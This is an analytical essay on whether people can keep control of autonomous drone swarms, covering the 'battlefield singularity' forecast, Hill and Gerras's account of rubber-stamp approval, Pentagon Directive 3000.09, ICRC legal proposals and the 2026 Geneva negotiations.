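Chinese officers were discussing a similar idea at about the same time. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, predicted that combat would speed up until it reached a "singularity". At that point people could no longer keep up and would have to hand "most of the decision-making power" to machines (translation quoted in Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*).

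Chen qualified the claim with "most", and other Chinese writers also kept a role for people. In the version Kania describes, commanders would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". They would hold final authority without taking part in each decision, while machines did most of the fighting. That authority might be of limited use during the fight. A commander who cannot follow events may still be able to order the whole force to stop, but cannot pick out a single attack that should not happen.

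Kania found no consensus on any of this in the Chinese military, and thought it unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Senior officers tend to distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct a unit themselves. They might welcome software as a way to avoid relying on people they distrust, or they might be just as reluctant to delegate to software. The Communist Party also has reasons for caution. Kania recalls that the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they called the Party corrupt and incompetent. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a mixture of human and machine.

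The idea that war is speeding up has nonetheless become common in Chinese military writing. A commentary in PLA Daily (2021), the armed forces' newspaper, put the OODA cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones were finding and striking targets almost at the same moment.

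The last of these numbers is poor evidence that the singularity is approaching, although the numbers appear to be falling toward it. The cycle shortened in Nagorno-Karabakh largely because one aircraft could both find a target and attack it, so nobody had to pass the target to another unit. A human operator still decided when to fire the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, Azerbaijan's best-known drone of this kind. An army can evidently eliminate much of the delay while a person still makes that decision.

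### How approval can lose its meaning

Andrew Hill, a professor of strategic management, and Stephen Gerras, a professor of behavioural science, both at the US Army War College, have the most detailed account of how people would lose control. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second of three essays, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that an army could keep a human in the loop and still end up with machines making the decisions. (The college's website has since shown a September 2026 date on this essay, but it was online by September 2024.)

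Hill and Gerras dispute the official American position that people working with AI will outperform either alone because each has abilities the other lacks. They doubt that human judgement is so special, but grant the point for the sake of argument. They object that even a good decision-maker will decide badly if the system presents decisions too fast.

Human decision-makers face rising demands as more sensors produce more data, armies field more autonomous machines, and the links between them make every decision more complicated. Each human delay also makes the next decision more out of date.

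A bottleneck forms when software proposes attacks faster than a person can check them. Suppose software proposes ten attacks a minute and an officer needs 12 seconds to check each one. The officer can check five a minute, so after ten minutes 50 proposals are waiting, and the one on the screen is already five minutes old. If the targets are drones in flight, a proposal that old is probably useless. A faster officer would still fall behind, though more slowly, unless he or she could check all ten each minute.

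Hill and Gerras think the officer can then ask for help, give up or improvise. Help will be scarce because everyone else is also overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up. That leaves improvisation, and they describe three forms of it.

- The officer can bundle decisions, for example by approving attacks in groups of ten. The queue disappears, but the officer no longer knows much about any single attack.
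- The officer can defer to the machine, giving each proposal a glance and pressing "yes".
- The officer can change the machine's settings without permission. Hill and Gerras mention lowering the priority of some decisions, allowing more time for them, displaying less information, or letting the software handle more cases by itself.

If the officer bundles or defers, the records will still show that a human approved every attack. The essay's title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend cannot wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them, so they eat some and hide others in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders a faster belt. The same could happen in an army, because the officers' shortcuts would hide the overload from the people who could reduce it.

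Hill and Gerras's main real example is from Gaza, where Israel reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select people as bombing targets. One intelligence officer recalled that there was always more to do: "You have another 36,000 waiting." A second spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Israel's military has disputed such descriptions of the system.

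The officers' accounts, if accurate, are good evidence that people defer to a machine when the workload is heavy, but much weaker evidence that the speed of war leaves no alternative. Lavender's targets were people on a list, and no enemy machine was forcing the officers to decide within 20 seconds. Their commanders could have slowed the approvals, assigned more staff or accepted fewer strikes. A ship's crew facing fifty incoming drones can't slow down, because the attacker controls the pace. Hill and Gerras's argument is therefore most convincing for defence against a mass attack, but they have no example of that case.

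### If one side removes the human

Believers in hyperwar argue that an army's enemies would not let it fight more slowly to keep real human control. Their competitive premise is that if one side gains speed by taking people out of the loop, the other side must do the same or lose.

American officials have argued about the premise for a decade. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries did not, as Breaking Defense reported. He worried that Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, was too optimistic in expecting humans and machines together to beat machines alone. Later, as secretary of the Air Force, Kendall said more bluntly, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," a remark Hill and Gerras quote in *Beyond Belief*, the last of their essays. Kendall allowed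 that people could watch what the AI was doing but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene, so a human on the loop could do little more than watch.

Chinese writers have described the same pressure. A commentary in PLA Daily (2020) warned that no great power would dare to fall behind, even while AI remained unreliable. It called this a "prisoner's dilemma", a game theory problem in which two players each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

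The table illustrates this by ranking State A's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State B faces the same choice and ranks its outcomes the same way.

| | State B keeps human approval | State B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps human approval** | 3: an even contest under human control | 1: A is slower and loses |
| **State A removes it** | 4: A is faster and wins | 2: an even contest between machines |

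If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes human approval, A gets 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by removing it whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both states remove it and end up with 2, although they would have had 3 if both had kept it.

The conclusion depends on the rankings. Suppose that machines acting without approval attack so many wrong targets, including their own side's aircraft, that a state does worse by being the only one to remove approval than it would if both kept it. The 4 then drops below the 3, and each state would prefer to keep human approval as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If human approval also took so little time that A could do better against B's machines by keeping it than by removing it, the 1 would rise above the 2, and A should keep approval whatever B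 did. Calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that removing human approval helps a state win fights, and that assumption needs evidence.

Hill and Gerras add reasons to expect Russia and China in particular to remove human approval. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could replace missing soldiers. Authoritarian governments also fear coups, and plotters cannot recruit drones as they can soldiers. Both countries also fear an American lead. The point about coups is less certain than the others, because Kania found that China's wish for central control could also make its leaders reluctant to trust machines.

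The pressure also probably varies with the kind of fighting. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* calls it "undeniable" in cyber operations, where a mistake may compromise a network, and treats weapons that destroy buildings as the harder case. So evidence that people have stepped back from decisions in cyber defence would not show that they must do so in a drone fight.

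### The argument in full

Taken together, these writers' claims make up an argument with five premises. Nobody mentioned here sets it out in exactly this form.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Battles will demand more decisions, and faster ones, than people can make with care. | Empirical: a forecast about technology and tactics |
| People under this pressure will bundle decisions, defer to the machine or change its settings. | Empirical: a claim about behaviour |
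| A person who approves an attack without examining it has not really decided on it. | Conceptual: it depends on what counts as a decision |
| A side that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. | Empirical: the competitive premise |
| States will not accept that disadvantage or trust their rivals to show restraint. | Empirical: a claim about politics |
| **Conclusion:** People will stop deciding on individual attacks, whether or not they still formally approve them. | |

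There are two arguments for this view. Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will become a formality. They rely only on the claims about demand, behaviour and what counts as a decision, so they could be right even if automation did not win wars. The competitive argument is that states will openly abolish the approval step because slower decisions lose fights. If slower decisions did not lose fights, that argument would fail, but officers might still rubber-stamp attacks.

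Neither argument establishes Adams's claim about comprehension, which requires the further empirical premise that machines will learn tactics people cannot understand even afterwards. The conclusion is also limited to individual attacks. Allen and Husain expect people to keep choosing the aims of a war, and nothing in the table implies that they will stop.

### Whether it will happen and whether it should

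Some people who think combat may become too fast for human decision are alarmed by the prospect. Scharre, who did much to introduce the battlefield singularity to English-speaking readers, calls it "profound and troubling". If large swarms directed by AI proved successful, other armed forces might have to copy them to survive, but Scharre thought this was "likely decades away, if at all". He still expected the shift to take decades in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez (2025), who described the world in a summary as "inching toward" the singularity. CNAS, Scharre's own think tank, advertised the same interview in *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) with the claim that "we are hurtling toward" it.

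Others recommend the change. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), a paper in the Pentagon's technical archive, is subtitled *Take the Human Out of the Loop*. Husain argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, because an army can send a drone closer to confirm a target than it would send a soldier. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person assisted by AI. They cite research in which people thought job applicants less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. An officer assisted by AI might come to see targets as less human too, though a hiring exercise is very different from combat.

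Hill and Gerras separate "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it", and they accuse their opponents of letting moral objections influence their technical forecasts. Conversely, even if machines will one day make most decisions in combat, it does not follow that any particular country should hurry to build them.

Hill and Gerras therefore need another argument for recommending that the United States lead. They do not expect arms control to stop these weapons, but think it could prevent a costly arms race and keep systems without safety controls from spreading. A country with no such weapons, they argue, would have no place in the negotiations. But they also expect Russia and China to build the weapons out of fear of an American lead. If they are right, an American effort to get ahead would help bring about the race they want arms control to prevent.

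## The view that humans keep control by deciding before the fight

If a swarm fights too fast for anyone to approve its attacks, people can still decide beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long. Many military planners and drone developers think a commander makes the decisions that matter by setting those limits and then deciding to launch.

Engineers have long designed software for this way of working. An article in War on the Rocks describes CODE, a DARPA programme in which one person supervised a group of drones with commands such as "orbit here" or "follow this route". The more an enemy interfered with the radio links, the more the drones relied on their own software.

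### Twenty-five interceptors in a box

Suppose radar picks up attack drones heading for an airbase. The commander marks out a box of airspace beside the base, four kilometres long, three wide and 500 metres deep, and warns friendly pilots to stay out of it. The commander then sends in 25 interceptor drones with orders to spend ten minutes attacking any hostile drones there, without anyone approving each attack, and then return.

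| | Decided before launch | Left to the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The edges of the box | Where to fly inside it |
| Time | Ten minutes | When to make each attack |
| Targets | Small drones that send no friendly signal | Whether a particular object fits that description |
| Force | 25 interceptors | Which interceptor takes which target, and whether to send a second |
| Ending | Return when time runs out | Whether to break off a doubtful attack |

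Once the commander has approved attacks on a category of target, the most important decision left to the drones' software is whether a particular object belongs to that category.

The limits on place and time give the software fewer chances to make mistakes, though they do not make it better at telling friend from enemy. Suppose that friendly or civilian aircraft stray into the box at random, once every two hours on average. The chance of at least one entering within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/120), which is about 8 per cent for a ten-minute mission and 39 per cent for an hour. A smaller box would lower the chance further.

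### What remains of the operator's job

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, according to Sauer (2021). In *What degree of human involvement should there be*, he divides the operator's work into three roles: running the system, judging as a moral agent whether force is justified, and serving as a fail-safe who steps in when something goes wrong. Scharre calls the partnership "centaur warfighting", after chess teams that pair a person with a computer. He wants a fail-safe because machines, like an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m., follow their instructions even when the instructions no longer make sense, according to Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*.

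When the operator's only role is to order the launch, the job of running the system mostly ends at take-off.

The commander still makes general moral judgments before the fight, such as deciding that defending the base is worth the risk of wreckage falling on the ground below, and can draw the box to avoid a village. But the commander can't weigh a case that nobody foresaw, such as a medical helicopter that enters the box because its pilot missed the warning.

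People can hardly perform the fail-safe role in advance, because its purpose is to deal with what nobody predicted. A timer and a boundary will eventually stop the interceptors, but neither can detect that they are chasing the helicopter. A person with a working radio link and enough time could detect that, but would then be on the loop.

One of Scharre's examples, C-RAM, shows the value of this role. This American system shoots down rockets and shells and can engage targets without supervision, but doctrine required a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke write in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* that Scharre wanted armies to copy this arrangement wherever possible. He also expected that faster operations might make it more common, and perhaps necessary, for people only to supervise. His three roles therefore give little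 support to launching a swarm that nobody can stop.

### The Pentagon's rule

Official US policy includes much of the case for advance decisions. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". Tan notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

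The directive comes close to requiring fixed limits on where and for how long a weapon can fight. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The Pentagon must also test weapons against enemies who adapt, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

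Many weapons don't need the senior reviews at all. For the 25 interceptors, it would depend on what the Pentagon intended them to do.

| Intended use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only a particular group of enemy drones that an operator has selected, with no mode for choosing others | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Defend a staffed base against a mass attack by any hostile drones, while an operator can intervene | Supervised defence | No |
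| Defend the army's own drones on a mission, while an operator can intervene | Supervised defence | No |
| Hunt any hostile drone over enemy territory | Autonomous | Yes |
| Defend the base with no provision for an operator to intervene | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemptions for supervised defence cover only attacks on equipment, and a hostile drone is equipment. Much swarm-on-swarm combat would therefore fall into the categories that receive the least senior scrutiny. A sensible reason for this is that destroying a drone need not kill anyone, while delay could kill people on the base. The exempt weapons must still pass tests and legal review and meet the standard of human judgement.

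The directive does not settle what happens to a supervised weapon when jamming cuts its link to the operator. Its definition covers weapons *designed* to let an operator stop them, so a swarm could still count as supervised during a battle in which no operator can stop it.

Armies can also choose to use less autonomy than a weapon is capable of. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator watches. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack each target.

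It is hard to judge how strict the senior review is. Before the 2023 revision, FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process. The revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Congress later passed a provision on notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

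### The dispute over the rule in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), called for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can steer and control. The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December no revised directive appears to be public.

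The Pentagon is planning a new headquarters for drone warfare, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Officials have not always described the existing rule accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive permits weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input after activation. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

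A Senate committee proposed a stricter standard in June. Its draft defence bill would write the human judgement standard into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. The directive already includes a general principle that people should be able to deactivate AI systems that misbehave. The bill is more specific, and would make it harder to justify a swarm whose operator can do nothing after launch.

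Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone, when the software that assigns targets to many drones may be making the decision. Each of the 25 interceptors might fly to a target chosen by a computer at the base, and an official who examined only the drones would miss the software that selects targets. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include such software, but they also want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner.

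### Coordinated autonomy under human authority

Fink and Westlake put a developer's case to NATO in September 2026. In their approach, which they call "coordinated autonomy", one operator supervises several drones and keeps the final decision to engage, while the drones navigate and divide up tasks even when jamming disrupts satellite navigation or communications. They argue that without this coordination, people must manage every drone separately and units can't fight at the speed and scale that war now requires.

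They see human authority as part of a larger system that includes intelligence, planning and accountability after the mission. Because a drone that navigates perfectly to the wrong target has failed, they want NATO to define "decision-grade intelligence", meaning how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before an autonomous mission can rely on it.

Fink and Westlake develop such systems, so they have a commercial interest in this advice. They present Swarmer's partnership with Molfar Intelligence as a model. Swarmer makes drone software, and Molfar collects and checks open-source information. They add that NATO need not adopt one company's product, but the common requirement they propose would help both companies find customers. Their evidence includes more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine that Swarmer's software has supported since April 2024. This shows that soldiers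 use the software widely, but not how often operators rejected a proposed target or drones struck the wrong one.

Their model keeps a person in the loop as long as the operator can confirm the target. The difficult case is a drone that loses its link before the operator has done so. If it turns back, a person still controls the decision to attack, but the enemy can defeat the drone by jamming its link. If it attacks, it relies on what people decided before they lost contact.

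### When the forecast is wrong

A decision made in advance is only as good as the forecast behind it. Fink and Westlake concede much of this, writing that once communications start to fail, "there may be little opportunity to correct a weak intelligence picture", and that autonomy can speed up the consequences.

Tan describes how such a forecast could fail. A brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a "specific target group", so a person has selected the target. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, or whether the original human decision still covers the tanks it finds.

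The uncertainty grows quickly with delay. If each tank can travel at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, after five minutes it could be anywhere within a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, so the swarm has 16 times the area to search and may find more vehicles that look like the target.

Later human approval helps only if the person giving it has better information. NOTUS reports that in the first days of the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their reportedly outdated data listed as a military facility. An officer who checked the same data a minute before the strike would have been misled by the same error. Live video might have prevented the strike if someone with the power to call it off had been watching.

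The interceptors' commander has an easier task than the commander of the swarm hunting tanks, needing to predict only what will enter a small area of airspace over the next ten minutes and being able to keep most friendly aircraft away. Advance decisions are therefore easier to defend for short missions close to home than for long searches over enemy territory.

### Artillery and minefields

Supporters of advance decisions can reply that armies have always relied on forecasts. An artillery crew cannot call back an ordinary shell if a civilian car turns into the road after they fire. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine does not know which vehicle will set it off, or when. Few people would deny that someone decided to use force in these cases.

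The reply shows that a person can be responsible for an attack without watching the impact, but not that all advance decisions are equally sound. An artillery crew has to predict what will be at a chosen place, usually no more than a minute or two after firing, and the shell does not search for other targets. The interceptors' commander must also predict how software will classify whatever the interceptors encounter. Shells scatter around the point of aim in a way that gunners can measure, but 25 drones with the same software may all mistake the same friendly aircraft for an enemy.

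Mines are a closer comparison, because they too wait for a target that nobody has individually chosen. The interceptors are better in some respects. They leave after ten minutes and may be able to distinguish a drone from a helicopter, whereas a mine can remain dangerous for years and cannot distinguish a tank from a heavy tractor. But a mine stays where soldiers put it, so they can map it and warn people away. Mines are also an awkward precedent for the view that advance judgement is enough, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because of the civilians they kill. The Pentagon does not apply Directive 3000.09 to mines or unguided shells.

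Both comparisons are weakest when the opponent is another swarm. An enemy cannot redirect a shell in flight, but might use decoys to draw all 25 interceptors to one corner of the box while the real attack comes through another. The commander can use past traffic to estimate how often stray aircraft will enter the box, but not to predict what an enemy will do after working out the interceptors' rules.

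## The view that the law must require human control

Campaigners and many governments accept that a commander can make some decisions before a fight, but they want a treaty to limit how much is left to the machine. Their most detailed legal case comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that protects victims of war and helped to create the Geneva Conventions. It has called for new rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also want a binding treaty.

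### Three duties in every attack

International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, already applies to drone swarms. Its principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel can qualify by its use, but only while troops are staying there.

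The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule allows some civilian harm and sets no ratio, so somebody has to weigh that harm against the military advantage, even though the two are very different things.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They must check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

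When a commander sends 25 interceptors into a box of airspace, distinction concerns what flies into the box, and proportionality concerns the people underneath. Precautions include warning pilots and, where feasible, being able to call the interceptors back.

### Why a person must make the judgement

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that only people can carry out these duties. The law addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine can't be held accountable. Software can do technical work, such as measuring an object's speed, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful.

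The paper's main reason is that whether a person is a lawful target depends on context. To a sensor, a soldier who is putting down a weapon to surrender may look much like one who is about to fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. A lawful target can also become a protected person within seconds, for example by being wounded. An autonomous weapon relies on a "target profile", a general description such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed. The ICRC doubts that any profile could cover all these cases.

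The people who use such a weapon also don't know exactly what it will strike, or where or when. According to the ICRC, they must therefore be satisfied when they activate it that any strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can do this only if they strictly limit the weapon.

This argument does not require a person to approve every strike. The ICRC would let some weapons choose their own targets within tight limits, which puts it closer to the Pentagon's planners than the phrase "human control" suggests. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes a stricter view, arguing that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that armies may need to run autonomous systems at human speed.

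Stop Killer Robots says a key part of meaningful human control is an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in the setting where an army uses it. If Adams was right that people will be unable to understand future combat, the campaign would see that as a reason to ban the weapons that make it incomprehensible.

The ICRC also rejects speed as an excuse. If a weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, and the army could feasibly have used a slower one that let a person prevent harm to civilians, the law may require the slower weapon. But "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander who believed that a slower defence would lose the base could argue that it was not feasible, so the legal argument still depends partly on the disputed question of whether speed wins.

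### What the ICRC would ban and what it would limit

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The table applies its proposals to the 25 interceptors.

| Proposal | Effect on the interceptors |
|---|---|
| **Ban** weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | A rule such as "attack the nearest enemy" might pass; software that went on learning during the fight probably would not |
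| **Ban** weapons designed or used to attack people directly | No effect while the targets are drones |
| **Limit** targets to military objectives by nature | "Small drones that send no friendly signal" is too broad, because it includes civilian drones |
| **Limit** the duration and area | Ten minutes, in a box four kilometres by three |
| **Limit** the number of engagements | At most 25, if each interceptor can attack only once |
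| **Limit** use to places without civilians or civilian objects | The commander must know what is under the box as well as what is in it |
| **Require** supervision and a way to intervene, as far as feasible | An operator needs a working link; without one, the interceptors must destroy or disable themselves |

The mission meets several of these conditions, but its target description would have to change. The commander could restrict the interceptors to targets with the radar signature and speed of a known type of attack drone. They would then be less likely to hit a civilian drone, but more likely to fail to attack a new enemy model.

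The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could affect swarms more than the other proposals would. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show "emergent behaviours" that nobody programmed directly and that users can predict only as probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal, if they rely on machine learning.

That conclusion seems too broad if it rests on probability alone, since artillery shells also scatter and are lawful. The important questions are whether testers can measure a swarm's errors and whether those measurements still hold when an enemy is trying to cause errors. The ICRC lists deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

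### When drones attack only drones

A drone cannot surrender or be wounded, so a fight between two swarms avoids the judgements that the ICRC considers hardest for software. Armies have also let machines attack missiles and other projectiles for years, mostly where no civilians were present and a person could intervene. If software may choose any targets by itself, attack drones approaching a military base are among the most suitable. The Pentagon's exemptions for defensive weapons that attack only equipment reflect this.

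Critics can reply that combat between drones can still endanger people in several ways, including through falling debris. Ignoring air resistance, a drone hit at a height of 500 metres while flying level at 50 metres a second would fall for about ten seconds and land about 500 metres further on, possibly with its warhead intact. A defender must count the expected harm to people on the ground when judging proportionality. Shooting the drone down may still be the better choice, since it would otherwise explode at its target.

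Small interceptors can ignore anything as large as an aeroplane, but software that targets the much larger uncrewed combat aircraft must distinguish them from piloted jets. The ICRC's proposals might not protect the pilots, because the ICRC counts fighter jets as military objectives by nature and would ban only weapons that target people "directly".

Even small drones can be misidentified. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers and is likely to hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Many military drones are also commercial models, so an army's quadcopter may look like a journalist's or an aid agency's. The army's drone is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. Much of the drone combat that seems easiest to justify might therefore fall outside what the ICRC would allow.

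Finally, an army could reuse the code that divides 25 airborne targets among 25 drones to assign them 25 soldiers instead, if someone changed the target profile. Landmine law offers a partial answer, since states banned mines that people set off but not those that vehicles set off, and the ICRC says that such bans have not held back weapons for use against equipment. But an inspector can examine a vehicle mine's physical trigger, whereas a drone's target profile is a file that an army can replace after the inspection.

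These replies do not all require a person to approve each interception. A commander can avoid much of the danger from debris by moving the box and reduce the risk to crewed aircraft by limiting the size of targets. Better identification and testing would help with civilian drones. The possibility of reuse is a stronger argument for banning autonomous attacks on people than for stopping drones from attacking drones.

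### Which act a person must control

Suppose the camera on interceptor 4 detects an object and its software labels the object hostile. Interceptor 4 shares the label with the other interceptors, and interceptor 11 wins the auction for the target and hits it without identifying it independently. No single drone made the whole decision, so it isn't obvious which act a human should have controlled.

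In law, a target's label matters far more than the auction that assigns the target to a drone, because a strike on a medical helicopter is no more lawful if a different drone carries it out. Requiring a person to confirm each label would put a human back in the loop while still letting the drones decide which of them attacks each target.

The ICRC would place the essential legal judgement earlier. It counts a separate attack each time the system selects and engages a target, but holds that each attack begins when a person activates the system. If the interceptors hit 25 objects, the commander has launched 25 attacks with one order and must have judged all of them beforehand. This approach avoids the puzzle about group decisions, because it doesn't matter how the drones reach them, but it makes the commander's task difficult.

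Suppose each of 25 strikes has a 1 per cent chance of hitting something protected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 per cent. If shared software makes all 25 strikes err together, the chance of any error stays at 1 per cent, but it then brings 25 wrongful strikes. Both cases average 0.25 errors per mission, so a commander who knows only the average can't tell whether to expect occasional single errors or, more rarely, 25 at once.

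Judging proportionality also requires deciding which strikes to consider together. The ICRC would allow an army to weigh several strikes against one larger advantage if they serve a single objective, such as destroying an air-defence system. By that reasoning, a commander could probably weigh the risks of 25 interceptions against the value of saving the base. An interceptor's strike on a reconnaissance drone unrelated to the attack would need its own justification.

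### Who answers for an error

If the interceptors shoot down a medical helicopter, it is easier to hold the state responsible than to find a person guilty of a crime. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime.

| Possible culprit | Possible fault | Why blame may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Set loose limits or ignored a known defect | May have taken every reasonable precaution |
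| Operator | Failed to stop a visible mistake | May have had no link or too little time |
| Developer or tester | Hid or missed a defect | May not have known how the army would use the system |

War crimes generally require some guilty state of mind, so an honest mistake is usually not a war crime. The law can also punish commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a drone cannot commit a crime. Some states therefore see an accountability gap, which Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva talks, described to bdnews24 (2026). These states argue that new rules must close the gap because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

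The accountability gap also exists for pilots, who may go unpunished for an honest mistake, but a swarm can widen it by spreading one error among several drones and many people. The statement on responsibility in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes draft language under which nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This rules out blaming the drone but doesn't identify the person to blame. An army could help by naming a responsible commander before each mission and recording which drone labelled each target and which software version it used.

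### The text negotiated in Geneva

Most of the negotiation has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

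The group worked on a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair revised after each round. Much of the December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), restated existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians, as it applies to autonomous weapons. States would also refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

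The draft's main phrase on the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In early 2026, the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move could matter because human control binds states now if it is already a legal duty, whereas a new duty would bind only those that accept a binding text.

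In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to add a ban on attacking people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier.

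States that agreed on the wording still disagreed about its meaning. At the close of the session, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control "do not establish new legal standards" and should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon, according to another UN transcript.

### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have backed action on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted one resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia both against. These resolutions show broad concern, but they do not bind states, and some states that voted for more talks may not support a treaty.

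The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names seven states that led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

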